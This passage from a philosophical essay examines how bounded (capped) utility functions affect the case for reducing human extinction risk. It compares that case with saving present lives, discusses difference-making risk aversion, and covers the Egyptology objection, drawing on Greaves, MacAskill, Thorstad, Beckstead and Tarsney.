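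For the cheapest project to lose its priority too, the effective scale would have to be below 2.5 billion lives. This is impossible on the first curve when V0 is 10^10, whatever k is. It is possible on the second, but then the next 1.7 billion people would close half the remaining gap to the cap. At about 130 million births a year, they will all be born within 14 years.

A k of 10^7 is more extreme. On the second curve, 100 million further lives, which is less than one year's births, would cover 99.995% of the distance to the ceiling. Someone who used that curve would prefer the certainty of those lives followed by extinction to a 99.99% chance of the Earth-only future, with its billion years of human life, and a 0.01% chance of immediate extinction. This seems a strong reason to reject such a small k, at least on the second curve. With k at 10^10, the same choice involves 100 billion further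 lives, and more people might accept that preference.

Common intuitions about good futures imply larger scales. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people at any one time, and suggests that it intuitively has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. If it lasted a million years and each person lived for a century, it would contain 10^15 lives. If those lives cover half the scale on the first curve, k is 10^15. Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 points would then be worth a trillion present lives.

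None of this determines the value of k. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen uses an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling that is steepest at a world containing nothing of value. He thinks it natural to suppose that such a curve is close to straight for ordinary choices, and that its bend matters only for very large questions, possibly including human survival. But he adds that if the curve rises slowly enough, even the difference between extinction and survival may be too small for the bend to matter.

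### Does risk aversion help or hurt?

Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion seems to strengthen the case for putting the far future first, because the projects they discuss reduce catastrophic risks. In an earlier draft of their paper, from 2019, they explain more fully that a concave curve makes it more important to avoid very bad situations, such as extinction in the near future, and less important to distribute bednets in a world where extinction is far off. Tarsney makes a similar point.

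The model supports this only for gentle curves. Concavity lowers the value of both the future and lives saved today if a long future follows them. Which effect is larger depends on k. On the first curve, with p at 10% and V0 small beside k, the risk cut is worth more present lives than it would be without a cap if k is above about one eighth of F. The increase is never more than two thirds. Below that point the curve weakens the case, and at k = 10^10 the risk cut is worth only two millionths as many present lives as it would be without a cap. A smaller p widens the range in which Greaves and MacAskill are right, because lives saved today are then more likely to belong to a world with a long future. At p = 0.1%, k need only be above about a thousandth of F.

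The 2019 draft distinguishes this kind of risk aversion from risk aversion about the difference one makes, which tends to favour reliable near-term benefits. Greaves and MacAskill think the second attitude is inappropriate for an altruist. They also think it would have to be extreme to favour the best short-term project over the best long-term one, since they expect the long-term project to do at least ten times as much good.

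The later version adds that the argument is unaffected by whether risk aversion comes from a concave utility function or from Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that this choice can be decisive. He allows people to give extra weight to an option's worst outcomes. Mogensen explains that these may be outcomes in which humanity survives, because suffering could then spread much further and last much longer than the suffering of Earth's animals, which without humans will end when the oceans boil away in one or two billion years.

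Buchak has suggested that caring five times as much about the bottom half of outcomes as about the top half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Suppose that survival is equally likely to lead to a future of value G or to one of value −H, and that extinction has value 0. With Buchak's weights, survival is worth G/6 − 5H/6, so it is better than extinction only if G is more than five times H. Under expected value theory, survival is better whenever G exceeds H. In the central model, caution always counts in favor of survival because the model contains no bad futures.

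Buchak also argues that we must be this cautious on behalf of future people, because we do not know how much risk they would accept. Mogensen objects that this argument depends on evaluating each person's prospects from that person's own point of view. If a choice affects whether someone will exist, they have no level of welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist, so their prospects are undefined.

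### Lives that count only if humanity ends

Oddly, the formulas for d make a cut in extinction risk worth more present lives when extinction is less likely, because p is in the denominator. The curve is almost flat if humanity survives, so nearly all the expected utility of saving a life today comes from the possibility that extinction follows. In the worked case on the first curve, worlds where humanity survives contribute less than one part in a trillion. Suppose an aid worker must choose between an action that saves one person only if humanity is about to die out and an action that saves a trillion people only if it is not. With p at 10%, saving the one person has the higher expected utility in the model.

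Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case. Historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. The utopians can choose a modest benefit that everyone alive will receive only if the records are true, or the same benefit for a few people, who will receive it only if the records are false. If value has a ceiling, the second option may be better, because a good past would put the world so near the ceiling that the larger benefit would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas think that a modest benefit to everyone should carry a lot of weight. The same objection applies to the model, because the possibility that the world is about to end is surely not the reason to buy a bednet.

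One could fix this by leaving benefits to people now alive outside the cap. Each present life saved then adds a fixed amount of utility, whatever happens later, and only the good of future people goes through the curve. Let the fixed amount be u′(V0), the most that a life saved today could add in the original model. Saving a life now counts in full instead of one time in ten, which by itself divides the worth of the risk cut by ten. But extinction within our lifetimes would also kill about 8 billion people, and their lives are now outside the cap too. The break-even number becomes

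d ≈ Dp × (effective scale + 8 billion).

| Curve | Original model | Present lives outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| V/(V + k), k = 10^10 | 20 million | 2.8 million |
| 1 − exp(−V/k), k = 10^10 | 10 million | 1.8 million |
| V/(V + k), k = 10^7 | 10 million | 1.8 million |
| 1 − exp(−V/k), k = 10^7 | 10,000 | 0.8 million |

The largest answer is 2,000 times the smallest in the original model, but only three and a half times the smallest in the variant. The 800,000 lives in the last row are almost entirely those of people already alive, so that part of the case remains however low the ceiling is. Counting years of life instead would make it somewhat weaker relative to bednets, which mostly save young children. At $4,000 per life, the variant's break-even price for a 0.01-point cut ranges from $3.2 billion to $11.2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety, $10 billion, falls inside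 that range, so on their cautious estimate AI safety and bednets are similarly cost-effective.

The variant has its own weaknesses. A capped theory does not determine how much a present life should count against the capped future, and u′(V0) is only one choice. If each present life counted ten times as much, the effective scale in the formula would shrink by a factor of ten, while the 8 billion would stay the same. The variant also favours people for being alive now. The people of the next century will be inside the cap while we make our plans and outside it once they are born, so they may have good reason to undo what we judged best.

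### If the danger never passes

The worked case combined a 10% risk of extinction soon with a future of 10^17 lives. Both can hold only if the risk later falls, because at a constant 10% per century, humanity could expect only nine more centuries.

The philosopher David Thorstad builds an argument on this in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and that extinction has the same probability r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

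v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r, the risk of extinction per century, is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if r is 0.1%. The 20% figure is close to several well-known estimates for this century. In this model, a high and lasting risk makes the future worth much less, although people who think extinction is likely usually take that as a reason to prioritize preventing it.

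An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and leaves later risks alone, is worth f × v. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to reducing the risk. If the nth century is worth n times v, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If the nth century is worth n² times v, the cut is worth 4.5v. If centuries have equal value but the action cuts a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century, it is worth only 0.56v. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends this kind of model and likewise finds that mitigation has great value only if its effects persist for a relatively long time.

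A companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), applies the point to published estimates. In one, Bostrom multiplied 10^16 future lives on Earth by a 10^−8 cut in risk and got 100 million lives. This is correct only if the cut gives humanity an additional 10^−8 chance of lasting the full billion years. Even a total chance of 10^−8 requires the risk per century to average less than two in a million over ten million centuries. Thorstad also revises a 2017 estimate that, on one of its three models, put the cost of a $250 billion biosecurity programme at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Once he adds a 20% total risk of extinction in each century, the cost is $7,100 to $20,000, compared with about $100 for good global health programmes.

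The future is large again if humanity is in what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, with high risk for a few centuries and very low risk afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then 0.01%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of human life. The value falls to 3 centuries if the perils last 20 centuries, and to 0.1 if they last 50. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make the risk fall that far that soon. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perils, for instance by putting one system in charge of managing the risks.

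How much a cap removes depends heavily on which of these pictures is right. Suppose each century is worth 10^10 lives, V0 and k are also 10^10, and we again cut this century's risk by 0.01 points.

| Curve | 20% risk in every century | 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5 million lives | 8 billion lives |
| V/(V + k) | 3.6 million | 6.4 million |
| 1 − exp(−V/k) | 3.2 million | 3.6 million |

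The cap removes about a third of the value of the cut if risk persists, and more than 99.9% if the perils end soon. The values in the two capped rows differ little between the columns because, with k at 10^10, the first few centuries of survival already use up most of the scale and later centuries add little. Thorstad's objection therefore greatly weakens the uncapped argument, but it removes less than half of the value that remains under a cap of this size.

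At least on the second curve, the cap reduces the answer by the same proportion whatever the persistent risk, r. The capped answer is the uncapped one multiplied by k(1 − exp(−v/k))/v, which does not contain r. A lower risk makes the future longer, and the curve discounts the added centuries heavily. But a lower risk also makes people saved today more likely to belong to a world with a long future, and the curve discounts their lives correspondingly. The factor is 0.63 when k equals v. When k is 10^7, it is 0.001, which reduces the 5 million lives in the first column to 5,000.

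## What the cap applies to: the whole world, the reachable future or the difference made

The model that compared present lives with extinction risk applied the cap to the good in human history, past and future, and counted nothing else in the universe. The cap could instead limit the value of the whole universe, the part that our actions can still affect, or the difference that a person or a species makes. The curve can stay the same in every version, but the world starts from a different point on it.

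The table uses the earlier choice between a project that cuts a 10% risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and saving people alive today, with a future of 10^17 lives and k = 10^10. Each figure is the number of present lives that the risk reduction is worth. In the second row, the universe contains other good equal to a trillion long happy lives. In the fourth, a billion lives' worth of good still lies ahead even if humanity dies out soon.

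| What the cap applies to | V/(V + k) | 1 − exp(−V/k) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| The whole universe | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Human history and its future | 20 million | 10 million |
| The causal future | 11 million | 10 million |
| The difference one agent makes | 1 million | 1 million |

### The whole universe

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* treats a cap on the value of the whole universe as the most natural version, and argues that it would have almost no practical effect. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilizations, that everything humanity could add would move its value along only a short stretch of the curve. Because the curve is smooth, that stretch would be almost straight, so value would still rise nearly in proportion to what humanity added.

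On the first curve, the trillion lives elsewhere raise the effective scale from V0 + k to V0 + B + k, so the risk cut is worth about 50 times as many present lives as when only human history counts. If B were far larger than F, that number of lives would approach the uncapped ten trillion. On the second curve, the background makes no difference because it shrinks the slope and the gap below the ceiling in the same proportion. Forethought's argument therefore works only with a curve like the first, or with a k much larger than the future at stake.

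If the cap applies to the whole universe, the ranking of our options can also depend on what happens in distant galaxies. This gives defenders of a cap a reason to look for a narrower way to apply it.

### The reachable future

One narrower rule counts only the good in our causal future, the region of space and time that our actions can still influence. Tarsney and Thomas, using Bostrom's term, call this a "causal domain restriction". It leaves out ancient Egyptians, dinosaurs and any civilization too far away for us to reach. Tarsney and Thomas see its appeal, since many people feel that the welfare of ancient humans cannot matter to a decision today, and nobody knows much about life elsewhere.

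In the extinction case, the restriction removes most of the secured value. This makes little difference when k is 10^10, but it matters more when k is 10^7. On the first curve, the risk cut was worth 10 million present lives however small k was, because the good in human history counted. Without the past, it is worth about 1 million.

Tarsney and Thomas object that the restriction gives up an attractive part of consequentialism, the idea that we have reason to make the world better from an impartial point of view. If an act would make the world as a whole better, that is plainly a reason to do it. It is much harder to explain why improving the agent's own causal future should count in favor of an act that makes the world as a whole worse. They trace the point to the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1914.

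They also give an example, based on one by Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two agents with the same theory and perfect information work against each other. Both are average utilitarians who count only people in their own causal future. The first agent, A, must create either one person with welfare 0, who will die before the second agent, B, acts, or one person with welfare −1, who will live afterwards. B then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

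| A creates | B creates | Average in A's causal future | Average in B's causal future |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If A creates the person with welfare 0, that person is no longer in B's causal future when B chooses, so B creates the single person at 6. If A creates the person with welfare −1, B creates three people at 5 to dilute the bad life. A foresees this, compares an average of 3 with one of 3.5, and creates the person with the bad life. They end up with the last row, although both would have preferred the second, where the average is 3.75 for A and 5 for B.

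A cap on total good can cause the same trouble as average utilitarianism when outcomes are uncertain. Let utility be V/(V + 10), and suppose that 90 units of good will exist between A's choice and B's. B can then have 10 further units for sure, or toss a coin for 2 or 30. B counts only the good still to come, and so scores the sure thing at 0.500 and the toss at 0.458. A also counts the 90 units, and so scores the toss at 0.913 and the sure thing at 0.909. If A can remove B's safe option by losing one unit of good, A will do so, because a toss for 1 or 29 still scores 0.912. Both agents would prefer the toss for 2 or 30 to this result.

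On this curve, each generation leaves good that has already happened out of its calculations, so it would find its successors too cautious. The exponential curve avoids this conflict because adding 90 units to every outcome leaves its rankings unchanged. Tarsney and Thomas note that a single agent could also avoid the conflict by making a plan and sticking to it.

The background may still be large under this restriction. Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that 10^12 wild mammals and 10^14 wild vertebrates will live during the next century, and most human choices will hardly change how many of them live at each level of welfare. But these numbers matter for a cap on total good only if the animals' lives add up to much good or bad, and Tarsney and Thomas think the animals' average welfare is probably close to zero.

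### The difference one agent makes

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor called Evie with $1,000 to give. Evie accepts that giving to reduce extinction risk has the higher expected value. But the chance that her money prevents extinction might be one in a trillion trillion, while giving it to a global health charity would probably do some good. People in her position often choose global health and call themselves risk-averse. Greaves and colleagues point out that this explains the choice only if they are averse to risk in the difference they make themselves, rather than in how well the world goes.

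The difference an act makes is the value of the world if the agent does it, minus its value if the agent does nothing. This differs from directly causing something good. Greaves and colleagues imagine a passer-by who jumps into a pond to save a child before a better rescuer can. She directly causes the rescue, but the difference she makes is negative if jumping in lowers the child's chances.

This version applies the capped curve to this difference. The project has a 0.0001 chance of making a difference of 10^17 lives, which counts as almost exactly 1, so it scores 0.0001. Saving d people for certain scores about d/k. The two are equal when d is 0.0001 × k, or 1 million lives. The probability p doesn't affect this result because a saved life now counts the same whether or not humanity survives, so this version avoids the odd result that a life saved today matters mainly if extinction follows.

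What the cap applies to can also change which charity does more good. With k at 10^10 and the cap on one agent's difference, $1 billion spent on AI safety is worth 100,000 present lives on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, while the same amount spent on bednets would save 250,000. With the cap on human history, AI safety is four or eight times as good as bednets, depending on the curve. With the cap on one agent's difference, k would have to be above 25 billion for AI safety to do more good than bednets.

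All this assumes that a project makes a difference only if it averts an extinction that would otherwise have happened. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* notes that lowering the probability of a catastrophe could itself count as the difference, though two of its three models of difference-making risk aversion require an averted catastrophe. If the difference is the change in expected value, the project is certain to make a difference of 10^13 lives. Because the curve always rises, only a sure benefit of 10^13 lives ties with the project, so the cap doesn't affect how the project compares with sure benefits.

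### Choosing the dominated option

Without a cap or any aversion to risk, ranking acts by the expected difference they make gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. An act's expected difference is its expected value minus the expected value of doing nothing, and the amount subtracted is the same for every act. A curved utility function can change the ranking because it transforms the difference before the average is taken.

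Greaves and colleagues show that the result can conflict with stochastic dominance. The following case uses the numbers from their example, read as billions of lives. A fair coin decides whether a deadly threat appears. Without the threat, humanity has a future of 10 billion lives. With it, humanity has no future unless someone acts. An agent can either provide a benefit worth 10 billion lives whether or not the threat appears, or build a shield that secures a future of 22 billion lives if the threat appears and does nothing if it doesn't.

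| Option | No threat | Threat | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| Benefit | 20 | 10 | 10 or 10 |
| Shield | 10 | 22 | 0 or 22 |

The benefit gives equal chances of a total of 10 or 20, and the shield gives equal chances of 10 or 22. For someone who cares only about how well the world goes, it does not matter which side of the coin brings the higher total, so the shield is clearly better.

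Applying the curve D/(D + 10) to the difference D, however, gives the benefit a score of 0.5 and the shield a score of 0.34 (half of 22/32), so the capped agent chooses the benefit.

Greaves and colleagues show that the conflict arises for any kind of risk aversion about the difference one makes, if the dominating option's advantage is small enough. A ceiling makes the conflict worse because the sure benefit of 10 already reaches half the ceiling, so no future the shield might secure can make up for its 50% chance of changing nothing. The agent would choose the benefit even if the shield gave an equal chance of 10 billion lives and 10^52 lives.

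The example needs the threat and the shield's effect to be correlated, which may look contrived. But Tarsney (2018) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that with enough uncertainty about background value, many gambles with higher expected value stochastically dominate safer options. An agent who turns down such gambles because they would probably make no difference may then choose dominated options quite often.

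### Many agents, each with a cap

Greaves and colleagues also consider what happens when several people reason this way. In their example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does some harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. Each prefers the safe project if the harm is small enough, so together they save four lives and do the harm twice. If both had chosen the risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm.

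The same pattern can lead to human extinction. Suppose a million donors know that one of a million possible threats will end humanity in a century, but not which one. Each donor can either fund a complete defence against a different threat or save 2,000 people for certain. Let k be a billion and the future 10^17 lives. A defence has a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference that counts as almost 1, so it scores about 0.000001. Saving 2,000 people scores about 0.000002. Every donor therefore saves 2,000 people, whatever the others do. Together they save two billion people, and a century later humanity dies out. If they had all funded defences, one of those defences would have prevented the extinction.

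A single agent with all the money and the same curve would fund the defences. For that agent, saving two billion lives has a utility of 0.67, and saving 10^17 lives has a utility of almost 1. The separate donors don't fund the defences because each measures their own impact from the bottom of the curve, where 2,000 lives count almost in full, and none can credit their own donation with more than a tiny chance of saving the future.

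Greaves and colleagues prove that expected utility maximizers who share beliefs and a utility function over outcomes need never be trapped in this way. If everyone else plays their part in the combination of acts with the highest expected utility, no one can do better by departing from it alone. A capped function of the world's total good can serve as the shared utility function, so the trap comes from separately capping the difference each agent makes.

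People could instead cap the difference they make as a group. Greaves and colleagues accept that Rio and Renzo would then choose well, but ask why the group should include only those two rather than everyone. They suspect that this reasoning leads people to give up difference-making and return to ordinary concern for the world. Treating all of humanity as the group would avoid the donors' mistake, but several civilizations that each capped their own difference could repeat it on a larger scale.

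### What counts as doing nothing

The difference an agent makes depends on the baseline it is measured against. Greaves and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" is clear enough, but *Better difference-making views* argues that using it as the baseline biases choices towards inaction. Suppose that an act and doing nothing each have a 50% chance of leading to a tornado, but the act leads to one exactly when doing nothing would not. The act is then equally likely to prevent a tornado or cause one. Someone averse to risk in the difference they make will do nothing, although the chance of a tornado is the same either way. Nearly every act has side effects of this kind, and those on the far future could be enormous.

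If the baseline is a person's existing plan, the bias favours that plan instead. A donor with a standing order to a charity that works on extinction risk would have to treat switching to bednets as a small gamble with humanity's future.

One repair is to use a symmetric S-shaped curve, which flattens for large losses as well as large gains. In the tornado case, the act then ranks equal to doing nothing. The repair does not help in the shield example, because every difference there is zero or positive.

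Another repair sorts the outcomes of each option from worst to best before comparing them. Doing nothing becomes 0 and 10, the benefit becomes 10 and 20, and the shield becomes 10 and 22. The differences are 10 and 10 for the benefit and 10 and 12 for the shield, so the shield ranks higher. Sorting always respects stochastic dominance, but it requires the agent to consider the total value of the world in each case, including the welfare of beings the choice does not affect. Leaving those beings out brings back violations of dominance.

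### Why someone might accept the costs

A defender of difference-making could answer that dominance in this sense is the wrong test. Choosing an option that is worse in every possible state of the world is plainly a mistake, but a single agent who caps their own difference never does so. In the shield example, the benefit turns out better if the threat never appears. Someone who thinks that an act's effects in each state are what matter may not care that the shield has a better overall distribution of totals.

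Greaves and colleagues consider a different defence, that people want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, while one whose gift to extinction-risk work changes nothing may feel that the sacrifice was wasted. The same desire could lead a volunteer to hope that a landslide is severe, so that there are more people to rescue, even though more will die. They do not claim that such motives are always wrong. But many donors want meaning through benevolence, and it seems incoherent to seek it by making choices that a benevolent person would reject.

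These replies apply mainly to individual donors. Capping the difference humanity makes fits the intuition that ancient and alien welfare is irrelevant to our choices, and it keeps a low cap effective in a large universe. Forethought compares humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, what matters is what we do inside our bubble, however many other bubbles there are. The cap must still be low enough for humanity to get close to it with the resources it can reach, or the curve will again be almost straight.

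If the baseline is a universe in which humanity never existed, a cap on the difference made applies to all of human history and its future. If the baseline is extinction now, past achievements don't count, and the result is close to that of a cap on the causal future.

Forethought counts the violation of stochastic dominance as a major problem for this view too. The shield example illustrates the problem if the "do nothing" row represents the good in alien civilizations, which our choice cannot affect, and the other rows represent that good plus humanity's own. Humanity then prefers the benefit, even though the shield gives a better distribution of total good across the universe.

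## Why the verdict can depend on distant places and times

Capping the value of the whole universe avoids the dominated choices that come from capping a difference in value, but it makes decisions depend on facts about distant places and times that they cannot change. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) imagines world leaders commissioning a cost-benefit analysis of a system for deflecting asteroids. They decide that it is well worth building, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people who now live in an unreachable region of space planted life on Earth. A great many of these people lived in the past, and their lives were very good. The leaders conclude that, because the universe already contains so much good, the system matters much less than they had thought.

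Beckstead calls this ending "Our Surprising History". In another, "Surprising Cosmology", scientists prove that the universe is infinite and contains many happy and just civilizations some 10^1000 light years away. Many people think neither discovery could make the system less important. Some disagree, but Beckstead expects very few to say the system would matter much, much less.

On a capped scale, the leaders are right in one sense, because the discovery reduces the loss from extinction. Let V0 and k both be 10^10 lives, as in the earlier model, and let the aliens' past contain 10^12 lives. On the curve V/(V + k), the loss falls from half of the scale to about a hundredth. On the exponential curve, 1 − exp(−V/k), it falls from 0.37 to about 10^−44.

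But the discovery also reduces the utility of saving a life today, by the same factor on the exponential curve and by a larger factor on V/(V + k). The value of the asteroid system relative to saving lives now therefore stays the same on the exponential curve and rises on V/(V + k). On the cost figures used earlier, the survey of large asteroids needs an effective scale of 5 trillion lives to match bednets, and human history with k at 10^10 gives a scale of only 20 billion. Five trillion happy aliens in the distant past would make up the difference. The leaders would then have reason to move money from bednets to asteroids. This is the opposite of what they concluded, but their decision would still depend on the aliens.

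Doing good in general does become less important compared with concerns outside the capped total. Beckstead considers the common view that people may favour their own interests over the general good, within limits. If the general good matters less in a large universe while personal interests matter as much as before, ignoring the poor could be wrong in a small universe but permissible in a large one. One could avoid this by claiming that people's own lives also matter less to them in a large universe, but Beckstead finds that implausible and ad hoc.

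### The ancient Egyptians

The objection began as an attack on average utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace it to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and credit Derek Parfit with the now standard 1984 example. Suppose a couple could have a child with welfare of 50. The child would raise the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 40, but lower it if they average 60. The couple would therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. Beckstead cites Parfit and John Broome for similar arguments against views on which additional lives have diminishing value.

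The objection relies on separability, the principle that parts of the world unaffected by a choice should not change which option is better. Tarsney and colleagues explain that full separability between people, together with some other plausible assumptions, leads to theories that add up a value for each life. These include total utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off.

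The objection in its original form does not apply to a capped function of total good. The function always increases with total good, so adding a child with a good life improves the world whether the Egyptians flourished or suffered. When there is no risk, such a theory ranks worlds exactly as total utilitarianism does. Ng's variable-value formula is more vulnerable to the objection, because in a large population it depends almost entirely on average welfare. Under a cap on total good, how well the Egyptians lived can affect the verdict only when the options are gambles.

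### A trillion times more lives

Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which this dependence is extreme. The table gives the number of happy lives under three options. N is a trillion times n, and q is a trillionth of p.

| Option | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

C offers a vastly larger payoff than B, but with a very slightly lower probability. For some payoffs and probabilities that fit this description, a timid theory does not rank C above B.

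Suppose that the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy, and that nothing we do affects whether they exist. Then we create nobody under option A, n lives with probability q under B, and N lives with probability p under C. C therefore creates a trillion times as many lives as B with a trillion times the probability, and the timid theory still does not rank C above B.

The exponential curve gives this result when n is 30k. If the distant lives exist, the world is already within exp(−30), or about 9.4 × 10^−14, of the ceiling. C can add no more than that, so its expected gain is at most 9.4 × 10^−14 × p. B has probability q of adding its lives to an otherwise empty world, which would raise utility by almost the whole scale. Its expected gain is about 10^−12 × p, more than ten times C's maximum.

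B overtakes C on this curve once n exceeds about 27.6 times k, where the curve is one trillionth below its ceiling. The curve V/(V + k) approaches its ceiling much more slowly, so n would have to exceed a trillion times k for B to overtake C.

### Curves that ignore a known background

A defender of the cap might look for a curve on which distant events never matter. For backgrounds whose size is known, a classical result determines which curves qualify. Suppose that adding a known amount b to every outcome never changes the ranking of gambles. Then u(x + b) must rank all gambles as u(x) does. Under expected utility theory, this is possible only if one function is a rescaled version of the other:

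u(x + b) = α × u(x) + β,

where α is positive, and α and β may depend on b but not on x. The slope of the curve at x + b is therefore α times its slope at x, wherever x is. Moving a distance b along the curve always multiplies the slope by the same factor. If this holds for every b, the slope must be constant or must grow or shrink exponentially, so u is either linear or exponential.

Economists know this as a result about wealth. *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017) explains that a person with exponential utility is equally averse to a given gamble at every level of wealth, and that this is the main reason many regard the function as unrealistic. Presumably, a rich person can absorb a loss that would ruin a poor one. The Egyptology objection requires the same property for distant galaxies, so that what they contain does not affect our aversion to a gamble.

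If the total can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, no utility function with both a ceiling and a floor can keep every ranking the same whatever the known background. The functions that can are the straight line, which has neither a ceiling nor a floor, the exponential curve, which has only a ceiling (Russell's −2^(−n) is an example), and its mirror image, exp(x/k), which has only a floor. The S-shaped curve that Mogensen uses for human survival has both, so some known background must reverse some ranking. Someone who wants a ceiling and no such reversals has to accept the exponential curve, and therefore recklessness about bads.

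### When the background is uncertain

Nobody knows how much good distant galaxies contain. The exponential curve can also ignore an uncertain background Z, provided that Z is statistically independent of the outcome X of our choice. In that case

E[exp(−(X + Z)/k)] = E[exp(−X/k)] × E[exp(−Z/k)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. If the last factor is finite, it is the same for every option and cannot affect the ranking. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves a converse. If independent background risks that average zero never change the ranking, an increasing utility function must again be linear or exponential.

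The exponential curve still fails in Beckstead and Thomas's case because the distant lives exist exactly when C would succeed. The next table shows how much expected utility B and C add under four assumptions about the distant galaxy, with p set at one half.

| Distant lives | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^−13 | 0.5 |
| 30k for certain | 4.7 × 10^−26 | 4.7 × 10^−14 |
| 30k or none, on a separate coin toss | 2.5 × 10^−13 | 0.25 |
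| 30k exactly when C would succeed | 5 × 10^−13 | 4.7 × 10^−14 |

In the first three rows, C is a trillion times better than B. Only the correlation in the last row reverses the ranking. Such a correlation does not require galaxies to influence each other. If some unknown fact of biology makes it easy for life to take hold on new planets, distant galaxies could be full of life and our own settlements could thrive for the same reason.

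The requirement that correlated backgrounds never matter may be too strong. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* presents an argument, adapted from earlier work, that uses two gambles, H and T. H gives a St Petersburg gamble if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, while T gives the St Petersburg gamble on tails. The two are equally good. Suppose the background contains exactly as many distant lives as H would create.

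- If we choose H, the total is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.
- If we choose T, the total is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

T is now better by stochastic dominance, although the background is the same whichever gamble we choose. So some correlated backgrounds must matter on any theory that respects stochastic dominance. In response, Wilkinson requires only that independent backgrounds not matter.

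This helps defenders of a cap only a little. Under plain expected value theory, correlated backgrounds don't affect the verdict when the expected values are finite, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. They affect it only for exotic gambles like H and T, whereas under the capped theory they affect it in a case with just three possible states.

The exponential curve ignores independent backgrounds only if extreme suffering elsewhere is sufficiently unlikely. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument for recklessness uses a background so uncertain that the probability of suffering falls only slowly as its scale increases. With that background, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity on the exponential curve, so the curve cannot rank them. It is therefore not a counterexample to the argument, even though it respects stochastic dominance and is not reckless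 about goods.

### Discounting what is remote

One could instead give distant good less weight. A strict version leaves out everything beyond our causal reach and has the problems described earlier. A gentler version would make value shrink with distance, as some economists make it shrink with time. Beckstead repeats Parfit's example against discounting for time, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later injury counts as less than a hundredth as bad, though the injuries are otherwise identical. Distance in space seems no better a reason to care less.

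Discounting would also leave part of the problem unsolved. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the distant galaxy only makes their case more vivid. Even if the n lives were next door, it would be strange for lives we cannot affect to have such influence on the choice.

The philosopher Kalle Grill has proposed another way to prevent the welfare of ancient Egyptians from affecting whether a new child raises the relevant average. His "sum of averages" view adds up the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year. Doubling the number of equally happy people in a period adds no value, but a longer future still does.

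Tarsney and colleagues argue that this avoids only the most literal version of the objection. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians of her time, whom she could not reach or know about. If animals count, parents might have reason to avoid a year in which many cicadas hatch, so that their happy child has more effect on the average. People born in other galaxies in the same year would matter too. By special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant births fall in the same year, so the ranking of populations could depend on the observer's speed.

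They consider a further problem decisive. Each number in the table is one person's lifetime welfare. In outcome B, everyone is worse off by 1 and the middle person, j, is born later.

| Outcome | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | j at 21, k at 31 | i at 11 | 26 + 11 = 37 |
| B | k at 30 | i at 10, j at 20 | 30 + 15 = 45 |

The view ranks B higher, even though the same three people exist in both outcomes and each is worse off in B. Neither average nor total utilitarianism implies this.

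The same example counts against capping the value of each period separately and adding the results, which might seem a natural way to stop past welfare from limiting how much value future welfare can add. If a period with total welfare W is worth W/(W + 10), outcome A is worth 52/62 + 11/21, or about 1.36, and outcome B is worth 30/40 + 30/40, or 1.5. Outcome B again ranks higher, although it is worse for everyone. And if there can be any number of periods, the sum has no upper limit, so the view is reckless again.

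### Accepting some dependence

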